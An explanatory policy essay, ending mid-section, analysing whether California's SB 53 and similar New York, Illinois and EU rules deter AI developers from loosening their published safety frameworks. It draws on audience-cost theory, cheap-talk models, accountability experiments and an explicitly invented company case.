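# Do public justification requirements deter AI developers from loosening their safety commitments?

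## What the laws require when a developer changes its safety framework

A frontier AI framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from its most capable AI models. It usually names the abilities that would make a model dangerous (such as helping someone build a biological weapon), describes how the developer will test for them, and lists the safeguards the developer will apply if a model has them. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. In the United States these documents were voluntary, so a company could change its framework at any time and for any reason without having to explain the change.

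California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which was enacted in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. A large developer must now publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer may still loosen its framework, which here means removing, narrowing or adding conditions to a safety commitment. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether this duty deters loosening depends first on what it requires, which is rather little.

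Lawmakers left frameworks open to change because nobody yet knows which tests and safeguards work best, and the companies hold much of the expertise. Ziosi et al. (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence behind it, and government bodies gaining powers to check their claims. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends the same choice in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. A law built on this reasoning has to let companies revise their frameworks, since some revisions will be improvements, but the same rule also covers revisions that aren't.

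### Who must have a framework

The act requires a developer to have a safety framework only if it meets two thresholds, according to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The developer must have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It must also have had gross revenue above $500 million, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A developer that meets only the computing threshold must publish a short report on each new model, but does not need a framework.

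The framework must address catastrophic risk, which the act defines narrowly. The term covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The framework therefore doesn't have to include a company's promises about privacy or election deepfakes, and the company can drop them without triggering the duty unless it wrote them into the framework.

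SB 53's rule on changes applies to a developer's statutory framework, the document it uses to comply with the law. The rule does not cover other safety policies a developer may have, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

### Section 22757.12, step by step

The rules are in section 22757.12 of California's Business and Professions Code. A May 2026 copy, Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), has the wording the legislature enacted.

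Subdivision (a) requires a large developer to write, implement, comply with and conspicuously publish a framework covering ten topics. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that apply when a model crosses one, the use of outside evaluators, the security of model weights (a trained model's numerical parameters), and the risks of using a model inside the company. The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted soon after enactment, the law specifies no standards or methods, but a company must follow the ones it writes down.

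Subdivision (b) requires a developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The developer need not publish the outcome of a review that leads to no change. If it makes a "material modification", it must clearly and conspicuously publish the modified framework "and a justification for that modification within 30 days."

Subdivision (c) requires a large developer to publish a report whenever it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil the framework. If a developer abandons a test, its next model report will lack that test's results, so a careful reader could notice the gap even if the justification was vague.

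Subdivision (e) bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A justification for changing a safety test is almost certainly a statement about managing catastrophic risk, so the ban covers it. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so sincerity alone does not excuse a misleading justification.

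Under subdivision (f), a developer may redact parts of any document the section requires it to publish, including the justification, where necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The Attorney General could in principle obtain that text later in a lawsuit, but the public might never see it.

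The penalty is in a separate section, 22757.15. California's Attorney General, and nobody else, can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Four kinds of conduct expose a developer to it:

- failing to publish or send a compliant version of a document that the act requires
- making a statement that subdivision (e) forbids
- failing to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone
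- failing to comply with its own framework

The act does not list loosening a framework as a violation. A developer that weakens its commitments risks a penalty only if it mishandles the publication, misleads people about what it did, or violates the old framework before changing it. Even then, the maximum penalty for one violation is only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for the largest developers, which earn many times that. The act does not specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation, so it is unclear how penalties would add up.

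The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government entity, or where federal law preempts it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, noted in March 2026 that the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws.

### What the duty leaves out

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification". Correcting a typing error is presumably immaterial and abolishing a whole category of tests presumably material, but most real revisions fall somewhere between, such as changing "we will" to "we aim to" or moving a threshold that no model has come near. The developer makes the initial judgement and has some influence over the standard, because one of the ten required topics is how it revisits its framework, "including any criteria that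 trigger updates". California has no obvious way to settle what counts as material outside court. Cooley's comparison with New York points out that SB 53 gives the agency that administers it no comparable power to make rules. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, but only for the terms that decide which models and companies the act covers.

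The act also does not define "justification". A developer does not have to compare the old text with the new, estimate how the change affects risk, cite evidence, or name the person who approved it. The act lists acceptable grounds for redactions, and a developer that redacts for any other purpose breaks the rule. It lists no grounds for modifications, so "our competitors do not run this test" counts as a justification, as does "the test delayed our releases", provided it is true.

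The act also doesn't require advance notice. The 30 days evidently run from the modification, so a developer can adopt a weaker rule and act on it for weeks before outsiders learn of it and can object. The act doesn't settle which version binds the developer in the meantime. The penalty applies to a failure to comply with the developer's "own" framework, and the definition of a framework covers "documented" protocols without mentioning publication, which suggests that the new internal version counts from the day the company adopts it. But the act states the duties to comply with a framework and to publish it together, and until the new version appears, the only published one is the old one. The first reading seems better, since a 30-day allowance would have little point if the change had no effect before publication, but a court could disagree.

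No official has to read or judge the justification. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of risk assessments for models in internal use, but the act does not require developers to send it their frameworks or the reasons for changing them. The Attorney General can ask whether a reason is false or misleading, but a reason can be neither and still be weak. An opinion, such as the view that a test has become uninformative, is also hard to prove false without seeing what the company's own staff thought. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues more broadly that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

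The act's whistleblower provisions protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a violation to the Attorney General, and a dishonest justification would be a violation. When such employees merely think that a lawful loosening is unwise, the act itself protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

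The largest omission is a minimum level of safety, set by the law itself, that every framework must meet. A framework must cover the ten topics, including thresholds and safeguards, but the developer decides how much to do about each. The legislature observes in its opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but it did not make due care a duty. A developer could loosen its framework every year, explain each change, and still comply with the law.

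### An invented case

Suppose a company called Halden is large enough for SB 53 to cover it. In its framework, Halden promises to pay outside biologists to test each new model for six weeks before deployment, to see whether it gives real help with making a pathogen. On March 2, its safety committee votes to replace this test with an automated set of questions that takes a day. On March 16, Halden deploys a new model without the biologists' test. On March 30, it publishes the revised framework on its website with a two-sentence justification. The reasons it gives are that the automated questions cover the same knowledge and that the biologists' test had been delaying releases.

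If both sentences are true, Halden has probably done nothing unlawful. It published within 30 days of the vote, gave a reason, and still describes in its framework how it assesses biological risk. No authority had to approve the change, and nobody may fine Halden for giving a weak reason. But Halden has dropped the test, and the public read the explanation two weeks after the model came out.

Small changes to the story would put Halden in breach:

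- **The order of events.** If Halden had skipped the trial for a model it deployed in February, before the vote, it would have failed to comply with its own framework. Rewriting the document in March would not cure that.
- **Publication.** The deadline is April 1. If Halden published after that date, posted the new framework with no justification, or put it where few visitors would find it, it would have failed to publish a compliant document.
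- **Materiality.** If Halden treated the change as a minor edit and gave no reason, the case would turn on the undefined word "material". The Attorney General would have a strong argument here, given that the company removed a six-week trial. The argument would be weaker if Halden had only cut the trial from six weeks to four.
- **The reason.** Suppose an internal memo shows that the biologists' trial had caught dangerous answers which the automated questions missed. The sentence about covering the same knowledge would then be misleading. Halden could hardly call it reasonable under the circumstances if the people who wrote it had read the memo.
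- **The model report.** Halden's report of March 16 must summarise its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. If it implied that the biologists had tested the new model, it would be a false statement about managing catastrophic risk.

It is less clear whether Halden complied during the two weeks between deployment and publication. On March 16, its website still displayed a promise that the company had already abandoned. If the old version bound Halden until it published the new one, the deployment was a breach. Even if the old version no longer applied, the Attorney General might argue that leaving it online misled the public about Halden's compliance. A cautious lawyer would tell Halden to publish before deploying, although the act does not clearly require this.

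The laws also do not penalize Halden for being candid. In the version of the story with the memo, Halden would act lawfully if it wrote that the automated questions are less thorough and that it accepts the difference for the sake of speed. Any penalty for that statement would have to come from customers, employees, investors or politicians.

### The same rule in New York and Illinois, and a different one in the EU

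New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's rule on framework changes almost word for word. A developer must review its framework every year and publish any material modification, with a justification, within thirty days. The codified version in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still contained this rule in late October 2026. Like California's law, it does not define "material" or "justification."

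New York's surrounding provisions differ from California's in ways that could matter to a developer thinking of loosening its framework. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical. They nearly are, but New York's developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and a more detailed framework contains more specific promises that a developer would have to break or visibly withdraw. New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, and the amended act invites it to consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. However, the amendment removed the original act's own protections for employees who report safety concerns, and these employees are the people best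 placed to know when a published reason is not the real one.

New York's law also nearly included a limit on releasing models that would have applied however a developer rewrote its framework. The act that Hochul first signed, in December 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley reports that the March amendment deleted this prohibition, along with the requirement for a yearly independent audit. A bill introduced in May, New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S10456* (2026), would have the new office set minimum standards for frameworks; it was still in committee in June.

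Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like California's law, it requires developers to publish a justification for any material modification within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The penalties match New York's, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce them, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

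Illinois adds an audit requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to examine whether it substantially complied with the law. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, reports that the auditor gets the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, and must identify material deviations and recommend improvements. The auditor could check whether the developer published a justification for every material change, and might come across internal records that contradict one. But because the audit concerns compliance, a developer that loosened its framework should still pass if it disclosed and justified the change honestly and on time.

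The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires signatories to add a changelog to every update of their framework, with a version number, a date, and an account of how and why the framework changed. Because this applies to every update, a signatory cannot avoid giving a reason by deciding that a change is immaterial. Signatories must give the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models, unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. They need to publish only a summarised version, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the Code, a framework should also be "state-of-the-art". This standard is loose,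 but it gives the AI Office a basis for objecting to the content of a revision, which no official in California has.

| | What the developer must record | Who sees it | How soon | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | New framework and a justification, if the change is material | The public | 30 days | January 2026 |
| New York | The same | The public; the state office too, if it makes a rule to that effect | 30 days | January 2027 |
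| Illinois | The same | The public; an independent auditor once a year | 30 days | January 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | Changelog for any update: how and why, version, date | The AI Office, unredacted; the public in summary, where necessary | 5 business days | August 2025, for signatories |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus in these laws and in bills pending elsewhere, centred on implementing and publishing safety frameworks. There is less agreement about changes to those frameworks. The EU's signatories must quickly explain their changes, chiefly to a regulator. In the three American states, developers explain changes to the public after making them, and the law leaves it to the public to react.

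## Why a duty to explain might or might not deter loosening

Supporters of SB 53 expect much of the law's deterrent effect to come from the public's reaction, or developers' fear of it. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill in September 2025, it warned that without such a law, developers of ever more powerful models could have growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. In December, when it published the Frontier Compliance Framework it uses to comply with the law, it wrote that the act ensures that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" as models improve or competition intensifies.

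SB 53 only makes it harder to abandon a commitment without anyone noticing, so it deters only developers that want to avoid the attention.

Without a law requiring an explanation, a developer can fairly easily loosen a commitment without attracting attention. Frameworks are long, and readers can spot a deleted sentence only by comparing the new version with a saved copy of the old one. With a published justification, journalists, researchers and competitors know where to look. This should matter most for technical commitments that few people keep track of.

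The reason also stays on record. If a developer writes that a cheaper test catches everything the old test caught, outside researchers can try to verify the claim, employees can compare it with what they know, and critics can compare it with the company's next model report. They all have much less to check when a developer explains nothing.

A false reason can also lead to a lawsuit from the Attorney General, so the company has to give a reason that its lawyers are willing to defend. If it can't, it may drop the change, and outsiders will probably never learn that it was considered.

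### The objection that publishing is too easy

Americans for Responsible Innovation made the opposite case in November 2025. It argued that a company can discard a commitment, even at the expense of public safety, "simply by publishing an updated policy". It added that the act does not even require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that the company has found in a model already in use. The group prefers a minimum level of safety set by law, such as the ban on unreasonably risky releases that New York later deleted from its RAISE Act.

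Americans for Responsible Innovation's point about what the law permits is compatible with Anthropic's claim about what the law makes visible. The two organizations differ over how much that visibility harms a developer.

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a critique from January 2026, describes the theory behind laws of this kind, which is that investors and customers leave companies that disclose bad conduct, stakeholders press for reform, and companies behave better to protect their reputations. The article rejects this theory for frontier AI, noting that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological decline, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. These examples show that disclosure failed to solve large problems, but not that it had no effect, and a duty to explain could deter some loosening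 without making AI safe. The article argues more convincingly that disclosure needs enforcement and performance standards behind it.

The experts whose advice led to SB 53 also wanted more than disclosure. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies publish information and others have robust means of checking it independently. Amendments removed much of this checking from the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), they eliminated independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exemption to the ban on misleading statements.

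Defenders of a transparency-only law reply that a floor could do more harm than good. Dean Ball, who had worked in the Trump administration, makes this case in *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He argues that prescriptive rules on how to reduce frontier risks "are likely to cause more problems than they solve". He accepts that advanced models can give real help with cyberattacks and synthetic biology. But he thinks nobody knows how, when or to what extent these risks will appear, so he would have developers assess and reduce them themselves and tell the public how they do it.

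Ball relies on publicity, but he also expects courts to compensate people for actual harm under the common law, the body of law that judges build up case by case. If a company published a justification saying it dropped a test because the test delayed releases, and the model later caused the kind of harm the test was meant to detect, the victims' lawyers would quote that justification. That prospect might deter a careful company, although a lawsuit is a poor remedy for the largest catastrophes.

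Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), would require developers of widely used language models to keep a public archive of their Model Specs (documents that set out how a model should behave), with a changelog giving the rationale for each substantive amendment. Oddly, the section on safety frameworks has no equivalent duty to justify changes. It does require developers to state criteria for stopping training or deployment, which SB 53 does not.

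Ball's argument is about whether a floor would be harmful, so it could be right even if a duty to explain deterred nobody. Some who share his preference for light rules are unsure how much disclosure will achieve. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 but warns that its reports could become a formality, which might push legislators toward heavier regulation. That possibility gives developers another reason not to loosen their commitments, because visibly weakening their frameworks one after another would strengthen the case for the stricter law they want to avoid.

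### Audience costs

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, Fearon (1994) modelled an international crisis as a contest in which each leader decides at each moment whether to attack, escalate or back down. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is higher the longer the public confrontation has lasted. In this model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down.

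In this model, the penalty for backing down from a public threat has two effects. Leaders who expect the penalty are reluctant to make threats they don't mean, so a public threat is a credible sign of resolve. A leader may also carry out a threat just to avoid the penalty, even if the original dispute was not worth a fight.

The same reasoning applies to a safety framework, although it is a public promise rather than a threat. Developers should hesitate to make a burdensome promise they don't intend to keep, or to withdraw one they have already made. The justification duty is supposed to make them more reluctant to withdraw a promise by ensuring that the audience sees the withdrawal.

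Researchers disagree about how large audience costs are in practice. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, ran survey experiments and found them across a wide range of conditions. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for them in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Two of their explanations for this are directly relevant to AI developers.

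One reason a duty to explain might not deter loosening is that audiences care more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders do what they said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed confrontation punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. By analogy, customers who never cared about a biological-weapons test won't leave because a company broke its promise to run it, though employees who joined because of its safety promises might. How much a developer is punished for breaking a promise therefore depends heavily on who its audience is and what they already wanted.

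The other explanation is that leaders usually leave themselves room to retreat and have stock excuses for doing so. They can say that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, that a weaker response has already fulfilled the threat, or that a stronger one will come later. Snyder and Borghard conclude that an ambiguous commitment combined with a creative justification can reduce audience costs substantially. A developer could easily adapt all of these excuses. It could write that the new model is not the kind the test was for, that an automated test fulfils the same promise, or that the full test will return when a better version exists.

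A serious problem for the justification duty is that it requires the developer to produce an explanation, and an explanation reduces the penalty for loosening a commitment. The duty also draws more attention to the change, which could increase that penalty. Which effect is larger is an empirical question.

### A worked example

This case and its figures are invented. Halden, the company from the previous section, is again deciding whether to replace its biologists' test with the quicker automated one. Earlier releases would bring it an extra $125 million. If outsiders notice the change, Halden will lose $200 million through cancelled contracts, staff departures and political trouble.

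Suppose first that no law requires an explanation. Halden would edit its framework and say nothing, and it puts the chance that outsiders notice at 60 percent. The expected cost is:

0.60 × $200 million = $120 million

This is less than the $125 million gain, so Halden drops the test.

Now suppose that Halden must publish the change with a justification. The chance of notice rises to 95 percent. But the explanation persuades some customers and officials, and this softens the loss by 30 percent, from $200 million to $140 million. The expected cost becomes:

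0.95 × 0.70 × $200 million = $133 million

This is more than the gain, so Halden keeps the test, and the duty has worked.

If the explanation is a little more persuasive and softens the loss by 40 percent, the result reverses:

0.95 × 0.60 × $200 million = $114 million

Halden drops the test. The duty has also lowered the expected cost of doing so by $6 million, compared with having no law.

The break-even point is the amount of softening at which the duty leaves the expected cost unchanged. Write *p* for the chance of notice without the duty, *q* for the chance with it, *s* for the share of the loss that the explanation removes, and *L* for the full loss. The duty raises the expected cost if

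*q* × (1 − *s*) × *L* > *p* × *L*

The loss appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*s* < 1 − *p*/*q*

For Halden, the duty makes loosening more expensive if the softening is below 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37 percent, and cheaper if it is above that. But a higher cost does not always change the decision. With a gain of $125 million, Halden keeps the test only if the softening is below about 34 percent, so between 34 and 37 percent it loosens despite the higher cost.

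The break-even point depends mainly on how likely people were to notice without the law. If the duty always raises the chance of notice to 95 percent, the results are:

| Chance of notice without the duty | Softening at which the duty starts to make loosening cheaper |
|---|---|
| 20% | 79% |
| 40% | 58% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 80% | 16% |
| 90% | 5% |

The duty should therefore be most useful for obscure commitments and for companies that few people watch. When a well-known company drops a prominent promise, most of the audience will hear about it anyway, so the duty adds little attention, and even a mildly persuasive explanation could outweigh that added attention.

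The example leaves out some of Halden's options. It assumes that without the duty Halden stays silent even after outsiders notice the change, when in reality it would offer an excuse. If that excuse softened the loss by 10 percent, the expected cost without the duty would fall to $108 million, and the break-even point would rise to about 43 percent. If late excuses worked as well as published justifications, the duty would always raise the cost, because it would add attention without softening the loss further. Halden could also volunteer an explanation with no law in place, and presumably would if it expected 40 percent softening. The duty can therefore make loosening cheaper only if an explanation under the law persuades people better than one the company could have given anyway. It might, since readers may trust a statement more if lying in it is illegal, and a company that followed the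 legal procedure can present the change as routine. But this condition makes the harmful case less likely than the arithmetic alone would suggest.

Halden could also break the law by saying nothing. Adding one maximum penalty to its loss would make its expected cost 0.60 × $201 million, or $120.6 million, which is again below the gain. The duty could deter Halden only if silence cost it at least about $8 million more when illegal than when legal. That may well be the case, because lawbreaking looks worse than a change of policy, and an employee who reports the violation has legal protection. The original $10 million penalty that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection mentions would have been just enough by itself, though so thin a margin in an invented case means little.

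### When a stated reason carries information

An explanation softens the reaction more if people believe it, but they have reason to be wary. A developer that wants to drop a test will want the public to think the test was useless, whether or not it was.

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing directly by sending it, even if it is false. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a sender who knows something that a receiver does not, and a receiver whose decision affects both. They found that the sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. A developer in this position might reveal that a risk is "low" but not that it is 2 percent. The more similar the two sides' interests are, the more informative the messages can be. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), the sender can reveal everything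 if their interests are identical, but the messages convey no information if their interests are directly opposed.

Developers and the public have partly shared interests. Both want to avoid a catastrophe, but the developer gets most of the profit from a faster release and bears only part of the risk. A developer's explanations should therefore give the public some information even when they are unverifiable and nonbinding, though less as competition makes speed more valuable.

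A developer's stated reason is informative only to the extent that developers for whom it is false refrain from giving it. Suppose that 40 percent of the developers that drop a certain test do so because it is redundant, and the other 60 percent do so to save time. All the developers in the first group write that the test is redundant. If all those in the second group write the same, a reader learns nothing from the claim and should still think there is a 40 percent chance that it is true. If only half of the second group make the false claim, the chance that it is true rises to 57 percent (0.40 divided by 0.40 + 0.30). If only a tenth do, it rises to 87 percent.

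Developers will refrain from lying if they expect to lose more by it than they gain. In Halden's case, a believed explanation would save 30 percent of a $200 million loss and has a 95 percent chance of being needed, so it is worth $57 million. If a candid admission would save nothing, a believed lie gains Halden that full amount. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, exposure would have to cost Halden $570 million before lying became unprofitable. With a 50 percent chance, $114 million would be enough. The legal penalty is tiny compared with either amount. Most of the deterrent therefore has to come from reputational damage and the chance of exposure, which is why the loss of independent audits probably weakened the duty more than the smaller fine did.

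*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models situations between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and statements that nobody can falsify. The sender wants to appear better than it is, and its penalty for lying grows with the size of the lie. In the equilibria that Kartik analyses, almost every sender exaggerates. The receiver knows this and discounts what it hears, so a sender that told the truth would look worse than it is. Messages are close to the truth when the penalty is high, but many different senders make the same inflated claim when it is low. If a similar pattern held for safety frameworks, most justifications would be somewhat too favourable, and an unusually honest developer would look worse than it is.

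Different kinds of reasons would also deserve different amounts of trust:

- A specific factual claim, such as "the new test found every dangerous answer that the old one found", is risky to make falsely, because a document or an employee could disprove it.
- An opinion about the future, such as "we expect the new approach to be more effective", is almost pure cheap talk. Kartik notes that firms can pair reports that are costly to falsify with "costless explanations or justifications".
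- An admission that makes the company look bad, such as "the test delayed our releases", is believable because few developers would gain by inventing it.

SB 53 accepts all three. Since vague opinions carry the least legal risk, a cautious company lawyer would probably favour them.

Empty justifications do not necessarily weaken deterrence. If readers recognise a reason as boilerplate and ignore it, it has no softening effect, and Halden's expected cost rises to $190 million. The danger is an unfounded reason that people believe, which makes loosening cheaper. A true reason that people believe does the same, but then the change may well be harmless and the public has little to gain from blocking it. Ideally the duty would lower the cost of well-founded changes and raise the cost of the rest, but that requires an audience that can tell them apart.

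### Effects on rivals and on the first promise

Halden's competitors will also read its published reason. Suppose a rival faces the same figures and its own explanation would soften the loss by 30 percent. Its expected cost is $133 million, so it keeps its test. Then Halden publishes a justification calling the biologists' test uninformative. The rival can now write that it is following a change in industry practice, and if this raises the softening to 40 percent, its expected cost falls to $114 million and it drops the test too. The first company to loosen takes most of the criticism, and later ones can cite its example. This could keep every company from loosening for a long time, since none wants to go first, and then lead several to loosen in quick succession.

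Publication can also reassure competitors. A company that suspects its rivals of secretly cutting their tests may cut its own to keep up, but it has less reason to if it can see that their frameworks have not changed. This is close to Anthropic's argument that mandatory disclosure creates a level playing field. It works only as long as the frameworks stay strong and the companies follow them. If a rival publishes a weaker framework, that confirms the company's suspicion.

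The duty may also affect what developers promise in the first place. A company that expects to explain every loosening has a reason to write commitments it won't need to loosen, using "may" instead of "will" and setting thresholds that no model is likely to reach soon. Snyder and Borghard argue that political leaders likewise usually avoid threats that would bind them. They cite research on twentieth-century crises that found no case of a leader using a threat to create a new commitment.

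The example suggests that the justification duty adds only modestly to this temptation. With 30 percent softening, it raises Halden's cost of backing out from $120 million to $133 million. The promise's expected cost therefore rises by at most $13 million times the chance that Halden will later want to break it. SB 53's separate duty to comply with the framework is probably a stronger reason to promise little, because the Attorney General can enforce every firm commitment in it. Developers that published ambitious voluntary policies before 2026 have less freedom to promise little, because readers can compare the old promises with the new ones. But they can put their more ambitious promises in a separate voluntary policy that the justification duty does not cover, as Anthropic can with its Responsible Scaling Policy.

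## Experiments on people who must justify a decision

Nobody has run an experiment on SB 53's justification duty, but psychologists and political scientists have tested two of the assumptions behind it. They have studied whether people decide differently when they know they will have to give reasons, and whether an audience punishes a broken promise less when it hears a reason.

### Accountability before and after a decision

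Psychologists use "accountability" to mean the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999), Lerner and Tetlock reviewed the research and concluded that accountability can reduce a bias in someone's judgement, have no effect on it or make it worse. It helps mainly when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people decide than in what they decide, and have a legitimate reason to ask for a justification.

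These conditions are hard to meet. In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice." He added that people must also feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

One experiment behind this view comes from Tetlock and Kim's *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (1987). Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items on a personality test, then predicted the same people's answers to 16 more. One group worked anonymously. Before seeing any answers, a second group learned that they would have to justify their predictions. A third group learned this only after seeing the first 16 answers. The second group formed more complex impressions and predicted more accurately than the other two, and their confidence better matched their accuracy.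 The third group had presumably made up their minds about the people before they heard about the requirement.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people gave their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a nuclear weapons freeze and capital punishment. The researchers randomly assigned some to answer anonymously and others to expect to defend their opinions in a recorded conversation with a stranger, who was described as liberal, as conservative, or not at all. They also randomly assigned participants to write down their thoughts before or after stating a position, and scored those thoughts for complexity. Someone who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1, while someone who weighed the horror of some crimes against the danger of executing an innocent person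 scored 3.

The results supported all three of the researchers' predictions. People who knew what the audience thought shifted their own views towards it. People who didn't know what the audience thought and had not yet taken a position thought more flexibly and tried to anticipate objections. Those who had already taken a position spent most of their effort defending it.

### What this implies for a 30-day deadline

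SB 53 gives a developer up to 30 days after a change to publish its reason, but the developer knows about this duty before it decides anything. The duty therefore only partly resembles accountability that comes too late to help, and the developer is closer to Tetlock and Kim's second group than to their third.

A bigger problem is that SB 53 lets a company commit to a decision before thinking through its justification. In the 1989 experiment, everyone who had to defend an opinion knew this before stating it, but those who wrote down their thoughts after taking a position still tended to defend it rather than question it. In the invented case from the first section, Halden's safety committee votes on March 2 to drop its biologists' test and publishes a justification on March 30. If the staff write the justification between those dates, they will be looking for arguments for a decision the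 committee has already made. If the committee had asked for a draft before voting, someone writing it might have noticed that the automated test misses things the biologists catch.

A company can voluntarily follow the better order, which is to draft its justification before deciding, and a careful company probably would. A legislature could encourage this by requiring companies to publish the justification before a change takes effect, although executives could still decide before anyone started drafting.

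The duty meets some of Lerner and Tetlock's other conditions poorly. One condition is that the audience's views are unknown, but developers have a fair idea of what their critics, customers and investors want. SB 53 also does not require any individual to sign a justification, whereas Tetlock and colleagues had their accountable participants sign their names to make them feel more personally responsible for their opinions.

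If people adjust to the audience they expect to face, the effect of a duty to justify decisions depends on which audience executives have in mind. They may keep a test if they expect safety researchers to read the justification, but drop it if they are thinking of investors impatient for the next model. Brown (1999), in *Do the Right Thing*, found something similar among account, research and creative staff from several advertising agencies, who took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could also lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Such a meeting is closer to a company's safety committee than a student questionnaire is, and Brown reports that the effects differed considerably from those in the laboratory.

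Accountability could also deter loosening by making people defend their past decisions, even bad ones. Tetlock and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Fox and Staw (1979), in which decision-makers were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they answered to a sceptical board. Similarly, managers who had publicly championed a safety test might keep it because dropping it would look like admitting a mistake. This reluctance would benefit the public if the test was useful, but it would also protect useless tests. It would be weaker in a company where the people who wrote the old framework had left. Hall (2015), in a later review, lists squandered resources and flawed performance evaluations among the harms that researchers have linked to accountability.

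### Whether disclosure makes people less honest

In accountability experiments, people must defend their judgements to somebody. In related experiments, people disclose a fact about themselves that gives others a reason to distrust them. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether such disclosure protects the people who receive advice.

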